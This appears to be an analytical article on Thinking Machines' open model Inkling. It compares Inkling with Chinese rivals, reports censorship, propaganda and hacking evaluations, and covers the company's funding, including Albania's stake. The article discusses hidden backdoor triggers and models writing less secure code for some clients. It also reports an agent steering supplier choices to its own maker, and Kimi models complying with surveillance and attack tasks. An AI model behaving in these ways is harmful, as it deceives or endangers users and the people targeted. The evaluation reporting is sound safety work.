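A writer for Tech Policy Press asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to teach a history lesson, and the model gave a confident lesson that left out China's side of the history. The writer acknowledges that this was a single test. If such omissions are common, they are more worrying than refusals, because a student can see a refusal but has no sign that a lesson is missing something.

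Semafor reported on July 29 that officials in the Trump administration worried that widespread use of Chinese models could gradually move American opinion towards Beijing's views. They also feared backdoors that could leak users' data, although nobody has produced solid evidence of one. Semafor's account of these concerns comes partly from Cyril Gorlla, whose company CTGT builds models for regulated industries and had been in touch with the officials.

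Whatever the real risk, these worries already affect purchases. Gorlla said that staff at regulated companies were "stuck in paralysis" when they tried to get Chinese models approved. Lambert had argued more than a year earlier, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek. For those companies, the relevant comparison is with Nemotron, which Inkling beat on most tests, rather than with GLM-5.2.

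The main counterargument is that customers can download an open-weight model and run it anywhere. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on an American server sends nothing to Z.ai. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the models are "raw materials" and questioned whether banning them made sense. The counterargument is a good response to privacy concerns, which apply mainly to services that the Chinese companies host themselves.

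Hosting a Chinese model on American servers does less to address the worry about hidden behaviour. Anyone can inspect the weights, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and rule out that some rare phrase makes the model write bad code. An agent with internet access can also leak data from a server in Ohio as easily as from one in Beijing. Customers therefore have to test the model and restrict what it can access. They should do the same with Inkling, since its training data is also unpublished.

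Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate problem. Moonshot can't take back weights that a customer has downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones or license them on stricter terms, as it did with Kimi K3. The American government could also intervene. Lambert said on December 2 that Chinese models were "one cyberattack" away from losing their place in the US market, though he thought a ban would be bad policy.

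The cost of suddenly losing access is disputed. Ashley argued that switching costs "compound with every downstream customization". This is true of prompts, tests and software that a company has adapted to one model's behavior, but the fine-tuning itself is usually cheaper to redo.

Some of the concern is about influence in the wider software industry. A coding agent often chooses which outside services a program uses, so a popular agent could steer business to its maker. Amplifying (2026) tested this in July by asking the American agent Claude Code and two agents from Beijing labs, Kimi Code and ZCode, to choose suppliers, in English and in Chinese. When a task needed a language model, Claude Code chose its maker, Anthropic, in all 60 answers. In English, the two Chinese agents never chose their own makers. The test covered only commercial recommendations.

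American models may also absorb Chinese state media. Fortune (2026) reported on a Nature paper that looked for such material in CulturaX, a public training dataset, and on related evidence that China's information controls affect models built elsewhere. This evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, the only dataset that Thinking Machines named as training data for Inkling, so Inkling may well have learned from some of the same pages. Buyers concerned about bias therefore need test results even for an American model.

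### Cognition's test for propaganda and censorship

The test that Thinking Machines cited is Cognition's Propaganda and Censorship Eval. Cognition says its trustworthiness evaluation checks whether a model:

- repeats propaganda;
- complies with problematic requests;
- writes less secure code depending on whom it is working for.

Cognition runs the coding tests in the same harness the model uses for ordinary work. This is sensible because a model may build a surveillance tool when given a programming task, even if its answers in conversation are critical of surveillance.

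| Model | Built on | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot's own model | Completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human rights |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | "Matches US models" |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines' own model | "Strong patterns of censorship non-compliance" |

The results for the first two models come from a post that Cognition (2026) published on July 9. Cognition wrote the same day that, in one surveillance scenario, Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight attempts, while SWE-1.7 refused all eight times and raised civil rights and privacy concerns. Eight attempts are enough to show that the two models behave differently in this scenario, but too few to measure the rates precisely. A model that complied 70% of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of complying in all eight attempts.

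The 87% figure comes from tasks that other models refuse, so those models would score close to zero almost by definition. The figure shows that Kimi K2.7 lacks a restraint that its competitors have, but it does not measure how often a normal user would run into the difference.

For Inkling, Thinking Machines gave only the phrase "censorship non-compliance", with no score, number of questions or comparison. The phrase presumably means that Inkling answers questions a censored model would avoid. It doesn't cover whether Inkling would build the surveillance tool or write less secure code for some clients, since a model can discuss Tiananmen Square frankly and still help someone track a minority.

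The language of the questions matters too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An English-only test could therefore miss most of the censorship. Thinking Machines did not say which languages Cognition used to test Inkling.

Cognition is a reasonable choice of tester because it had found and published a serious fault in the base of its own product. But it sells models built on Kimi, so it also had a commercial reason to conclude that further training fixes such faults. If SWE-1.7's result is right, it weakens the case for Inkling, because a customer with Cognition's skill and budget could take a stronger Chinese model and train the unwanted behaviour out of it.

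### What Inkling owes to Chinese work

Inkling's expert layers largely follow DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2.5 generated some of the example answers used to start Inkling's post-training. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026), a Chinese commentary, focuses mainly on this borrowing. Its original Chinese headline credits Inkling's rise to borrowing from DeepSeek and Kimi, and the article describes this as a big reason the model was developed quickly, in about nine months.

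That is plausible, but the two kinds of borrowing have different consequences. DeepSeek published its design, so anyone can use it without needing anything more from DeepSeek. A customer who worries about censorship or supply has no reason to care who first balanced the experts this way. Chinese labs have borrowed just as freely from American ones, starting with Google's transformer.

The answers from Kimi are more awkward for anyone who wants a purely American model, because examples can pass on habits and opinions. The best recent evidence is a CTGT study that Semafor reported. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a question about China and a similar question about something else, to separate special treatment of China from general caution. Models from four American labs judged the answers. Asked about the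 detention of Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the new model said the evidence showed the state had held people in "internment-type facilities".

So a model can learn from a censored one without becoming censored. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over. Its model was built for financial reasoning, and if the training examples were mostly about finance, they would have contained little censorship to copy. Nobody outside Thinking Machines knows what Kimi's examples for Inkling were about. Still, most of Inkling's post-training came later, and some of it specifically targeted censorship, so it would be surprising if Inkling handled political topics just as Kimi does. Running CTGT's prompts on Inkling would be a good way to check.

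Thinking Machines apparently wants to end this dependence. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) reported on launch day that the company insisted its next model would train fully on its own, and another outlet reported a plan for self-contained post-training. The company did not mention the plan in its announcement. To show it has kept this promise, it would have to disclose the source of the first example answers for its later models, as it did for Inkling.

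### Kimi K3, one day later

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. The model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, third among all models, open or closed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Inkling had scored 41 the day before. The dates are consistent with one commentator's suspicion that Thinking Machines rushed to release Inkling first, but they don't prove it.

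For the first 11 days, Moonshot offered K3 only as a service. It promised to release the weights by July 27, and Anzen Research, which audits AI models, reports that they came out that day. Until then, GLM-5.2 was still the strongest Chinese model that anyone could download.

K3 is also harder to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each the weights take 1.4 terabytes, more than twice as much as Inkling's compressed files. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that K3 performed in practice roughly as one would expect from a Kimi model of that size, and that it would not replace smaller, cheaper open models. A customer with one server might reasonably have preferred Inkling. But the claim that Inkling was close to the best Chinese models may never have been true, and if it was, it stayed true for less than two weeks.

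K3 also intensified the debate over security. The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), jointly found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

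K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, about the same as Cognition later reported for SWE-2 Flash, its model built on Inkling-Small. A model built on an American base can therefore have hacking skills similar to a Chinese model's, so banning models by country would do little to reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking.

### The contest in the autumn

The table compares the best Chinese and American open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. The July scores are from version 4.1 and the later ones from version 5, so scores are comparable only within a row.

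| Date | Best Chinese weights | Best American weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15 | GLM-5.2, 51 | Inkling, 41 | 10 |
| July 27 | Kimi K3, 57 | Inkling, 41 | 16 |
| Mid-November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Inkling 2 Small, 31 | 15 |
| December 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Amazon Ergo, about 38 | 8 |

The November row depends on when two companies published their weights. Until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model scored only one point higher than Inkling 2 Small on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-November, Thinking Machines was letting customers train K3.1 Pro on Tinker, which it could hardly have done before the weights were released. Inkling 2 Small therefore probably stayed that close for no more than a few days.

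Lambert measures the same contest in time. He finds the newest closed model that an open model outscores and checks how long ago that closed model came out. By this measure, the best Chinese open models have usually been four to six months behind the closed frontier, and the best American ones eight to nine. He puts Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, at six months behind and thinks Inkling 2 Small was further behind. If Ergo's result holds up, it is the first American open-weight model to match the usual Chinese lag.

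Developers now also compete on licences. Brand recalled that most switched to open licences after DeepSeek released R1 under one in 2025, but some are now returning to more restrictive terms. Amazon attached a revenue-sharing licence and a use policy to Ergo, which Brand called "two steps backwards". Lambert counts Thinking Machines and NVIDIA among the companies that still use really open licences. Inkling's Apache licence could therefore matter more to a large business than a few points on an index, although Thinking Machines' separate use policy reduces that advantage.

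People in the industry disagree about what holds American open-weight models back. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in November, "It's not money, it's talent." He rated Thinking Machines' team highly but below Moonshot's, which he considered about as skilled as those at the leading American labs and limited mainly by computing power. Brand and Lambert also discussed a new US rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. If Patel is right, that rule could do more to close the gap between American and Chinese models than another American release.

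American open models also lost their most powerful supporter in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of NVIDIA. Lambert expects open models to lose much of the funding that Huang had directed to them. NVIDIA has nevertheless announced its next large open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for the first quarter of 2027.

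## Who financed the company, including Albania's $10 million

Thinking Machines Lab's investors include NVIDIA, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the government of Albania, where Murati was born. The investors funded the company as a whole, which also had to pay for Tinker, its interaction models and its staff. No public record connects any investor's money to Inkling in particular.

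### The 2025 round

Thinking Machines Lab announced in July 2025 that it had raised about $2 billion in its first funding round. The company was five months old and had no product. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included NVIDIA, AMD, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco and Jane Street, according to Atlantiku's *Albanian-American Mira Murati Raises $2 Billion for Her New AI Startup*.

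Some reports valued the company at $10 billion and others at $12 billion. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave $10 billion as the value before the investment, and the $2 billion of new money brings that to $12 billion. The new investors together therefore got about a sixth of the company.

### Attempts to raise more

By November 2025 the company was seeking up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* later reported discussions of a valuation as high as $60 billion. Forkast (2026) reported that the attempt failed and saw the return of three co-founders to OpenAI as a sign of turbulence inside the company.

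On September 3, 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The story first gave the amount as at least $1 billion, a figure many outlets repeated. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that The Information then raised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Accel was in talks to lead, and NVIDIA would supply about half the money. These details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. The firm is well placed to know, but it also gains on paper when the valuation rises.

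On November 6, the company was still preparing to raise $5 billion, the Russian journalist Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Стаценко added that a third of the team had left, some for Meta. No completed round appears to have been announced by early December. A valuation of $40 billion would be more than three times that of July 2025, but well below what the company had hoped for a year earlier.

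### NVIDIA as investor and supplier

On March 10, 2026, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines announced a multiyear partnership. Thinking Machines will install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA's next generation of AI computers, starting in early 2027. The two companies will also design training and serving systems for NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA made what the companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines but declined to disclose its size, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

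A gigawatt is roughly the power that 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). By a rough estimate, 28 of NVIDIA's GB300 systems could have pretrained Inkling in nine weeks. At about 140 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 4 megawatts, or 1/250 of a gigawatt. Axios took the deal as a sign that Murati meant to compete with the largest labs, which fits poorly with Inkling's modest launch but may describe the company's plans for 2027.

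Thinking Machines can't have trained Inkling on the Vera Rubin systems, because none will arrive before 2027. According to LatestLY, the company has a separate agreement with Google Cloud for GB300 systems, worth several billion dollars. It trained Inkling on GB300s and may have used some of Google's, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

NVIDIA is an investor in Thinking Machines, its main chip supplier and, through its Nemotron models, a competitor. If Thinking Machines spends NVIDIA's money on NVIDIA's systems, NVIDIA gets much of that money back as sales. Thinking Machines still benefits by getting chips that are hard to obtain. But when NVIDIA provides half the money in a round, the valuation is weaker evidence of what an investor with nothing to sell the company would pay.

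### Murati's voting control

Press reports in 2025 described unusually strong control for Murati. Her vote on the board carries enough weight to give her a majority. On a board with four other directors, for example, five votes would let her overrule all of them. The founding shareholders' shares also carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones. If the founders hold a share f of the company and everyone else has ordinary shares, the founders have a majority of the votes when

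100f > 1 − f

which is true whenever f is above about 1%. Other investors could own almost the whole company and still lose a vote.

Under these terms, investors couldn't force Murati to publish the weights of the next model or to keep them closed. Unlike small shareholders such as Albania, NVIDIA has influence beyond its votes, because the company depends on it for chips and perhaps for half of its next funding round.

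### The Albanian decree

The main official record of Albania's investment is the Council of Ministers' *Akt normativ Nr. 3* (2025), dated April 29, 2025, a type of decree that takes effect as law before parliament votes on it. The decree amended the 2025 budget to give 1 billion lek to the Ministry of Economy, Culture and Innovation. The ministry was to pass the money to the Albanian Investment Corporation, a state company it owns, for the government's participation in "Thinking Machines Lab". Parliament approved the decree in early June, according to A2 CNN's *The state budget changes again* (2025).

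The money came from selling assets that the state had confiscated, as Finance Minister Petrit Malaj told a parliamentary committee on June 3 in a speech published in A2 CNN's *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act* (2025). The extra revenue matched the extra spending, so the planned deficit stayed at about 68 billion lek.

The form of the stake is less clear. The government called its payment to the Corporation a capital transfer in the decree, but gave no number of shares, price or percentage. Malaj said the Corporation would act as an agent to invest the money, monitor it and receive part of any return. He also spoke of profits from a stock market listing or a sale of the company, so Albania most likely bought shares, directly or through another company. BalkanWeb's *Vetting*, an Albanian investigative television programme, asked the Corporation which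 company it had used to transfer the money and who owned that company, but got no answer.

The amount is slightly uncertain too. At the official exchange rate, 1 billion lek was worth $11.53 million, not $10 million. BalkanWeb found that the Corporation had recorded 867.2 million lek, which is $10 million, and asked what happened to the other 132.8 million, about $1.5 million. The government may have budgeted a round number and left the rest unspent, but no public account seems to settle the question. The Recursive's *Albanian Government Invests in AI Startup Led by Former OpenAI CTO* equated 1 billion lek with €8.8 million, but that euro figure corresponds to the $10 million.

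### A small stake and a large budget item

Albania's $10 million made up 0.5% of Thinking Machines' $2 billion round. If Albania paid the same price as the other investors, it got about 0.08% of the company, which was valued at $12 billion including the new money.

Albania's investment was much larger relative to the country's innovation budget. The table compares the full 1,000 million lek with three figures from the amended 2025 budget.

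| Budget item | Million lek | The transfer as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| All state budget spending | 615,421 | 0.16% |
| Funds for science | 1,491 | 67% |
| Support for innovation and technology | 1,349 | 74% |

Albania's $10 million transfer to the American company is part of the government's programme for innovation and technology. It is almost three times the 349 million lek set aside for everything else in the programme, and about one and a half times the €6 million that Albania gave its own startups in 2026, after doubling the fund for them.

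### The government's case

On April 15, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the investment as a change in how the state uses its money. "It's time for the state to enter and invest in companies," he said, according to Atlantiku. He had asked Murati whether Albania could join, and she had agreed.

In June, Malaj argued that the investment made financial sense. He expected the company to be worth $10 billion soon and thought it could later exceed $50 billion, and he named Apple, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA as possible buyers. He didn't discuss the possibility of losing the money. If Albania's stake kept pace with a rise from $12 billion to $50 billion, it would be worth about $42 million. If the only other outcome were a total loss, Albania would need a 24% chance of success to break even on average. That is a reasonable bet for a venture capital fund, which makes many such investments and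 can afford to lose most of them, but Albania made only one.

He also hoped for closer ties with a leading AI company, which could bring Albania knowledge, pilot projects, education programmes and help for local startups. But he described these as opportunities and mentioned no commitment from Thinking Machines to provide them.

Finally, Malaj said the investment would raise Albania's profile as a country that supports technology, and that Murati's success could encourage young Albanian entrepreneurs. Both effects are plausible but would be hard to measure, and Murati's success might have inspired young Albanians even without public money.

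Malaj told the committee that the company would first build on open models and later develop its own, combining text, images and sound. The company did roughly that, first with Tinker and then with Inkling.

### The objections

Critics mostly objected to the procedure. The constitution allows normative acts in cases of need and urgency, and the BalkanWeb programme argued that there was no emergency, only a deadline that the project itself had set. Malaj replied that the time frame was tight and the investment strategically important. The ministry had sent its request on April 29, the day the payment was due.

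The critics have the better argument about urgency. Rama had announced the plan two weeks before the April 29 deadline, so the government was not responding to a sudden event. Malaj also said in June that the company had secured $1.7 billion of its $2 billion target, so it was still raising money more than a month after Albania's deadline. Albania's place in the round may still have depended on paying on time.

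It is harder to say whether the decree was unconstitutional. In 2014 the Constitutional Court upheld a decree that changed the budget, partly because parliament had approved it afterwards. Parliament also approved this decree afterwards. The opposition Democratic Party made a different complaint on May 6, 2025, telling the election authorities that Malaj had broken the electoral code by changing the budget during a campaign.

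Erald Kapri, deputy leader of the opposition party Mundësia, objected that the government had decided to give the money "to a single person, without competition". Eduart Gjokutaj, a fiscal expert, said that using the Corporation this way avoided the rules on procurement, strategic investments and the budget. A tender would have made little sense for buying a stake in a particular company. Kapri's objection is stronger as a criticism of the government's priorities, because the government published no comparison with other uses of the money, such as a fund for Albanian startups. The money came from confiscated assets rather than new borrowing, which addresses the concern about the deficit but not about priorities.

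Most of the critics in the programme are opposition politicians. Its makers link other budget decrees to corruption cases, but they don't show that anyone misused the money for Thinking Machines. Their complaint about secrecy is still well founded, because neither the company nor the Corporation answered their questions.

Albania's lack of influence over the company got less attention. If the founders hold 30% of the company, for example, and Albania has ordinary shares, its stake carries about one in every 37,000 votes. With so few votes, Albania can't use its shares to obtain the pilot projects and training that Malaj hoped for, and would have to rely on Murati's goodwill or a separate agreement.

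### What Albania has gained so far

If investors do value the company at $40 billion before the next round, a simple estimate of Albania's stake is

$10 million × 40 / 12 ≈ $33 million

The true figure is probably lower, because NVIDIA's investment in March 2026 presumably created new shares, reducing everyone else's percentage. If NVIDIA got 10% of the company, for example, Albania's stake would be worth $30 million. The gain is still on paper, and the Corporation may find it hard to sell its stake because the company is private. The $40 billion valuation also comes from talks that had not produced a completed deal. Even $33 million would be about 0.5% of one year's state budget spending.

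At a 2026 ceremony for startup grants, Rama said the investment was the first of its kind by an Albanian government, according to a transcript from the Albanian Council of Ministers (2026). He said the state should also invest in local startups that have outgrown their first grants, and he planned special funds for this from 2027. He did not report any return on the investment or any project with Thinking Machines.

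Neither the government nor the company appears to have announced such a project since Inkling's release. Albanian companies and universities can download and adapt Inkling, as can those in countries that did not invest.
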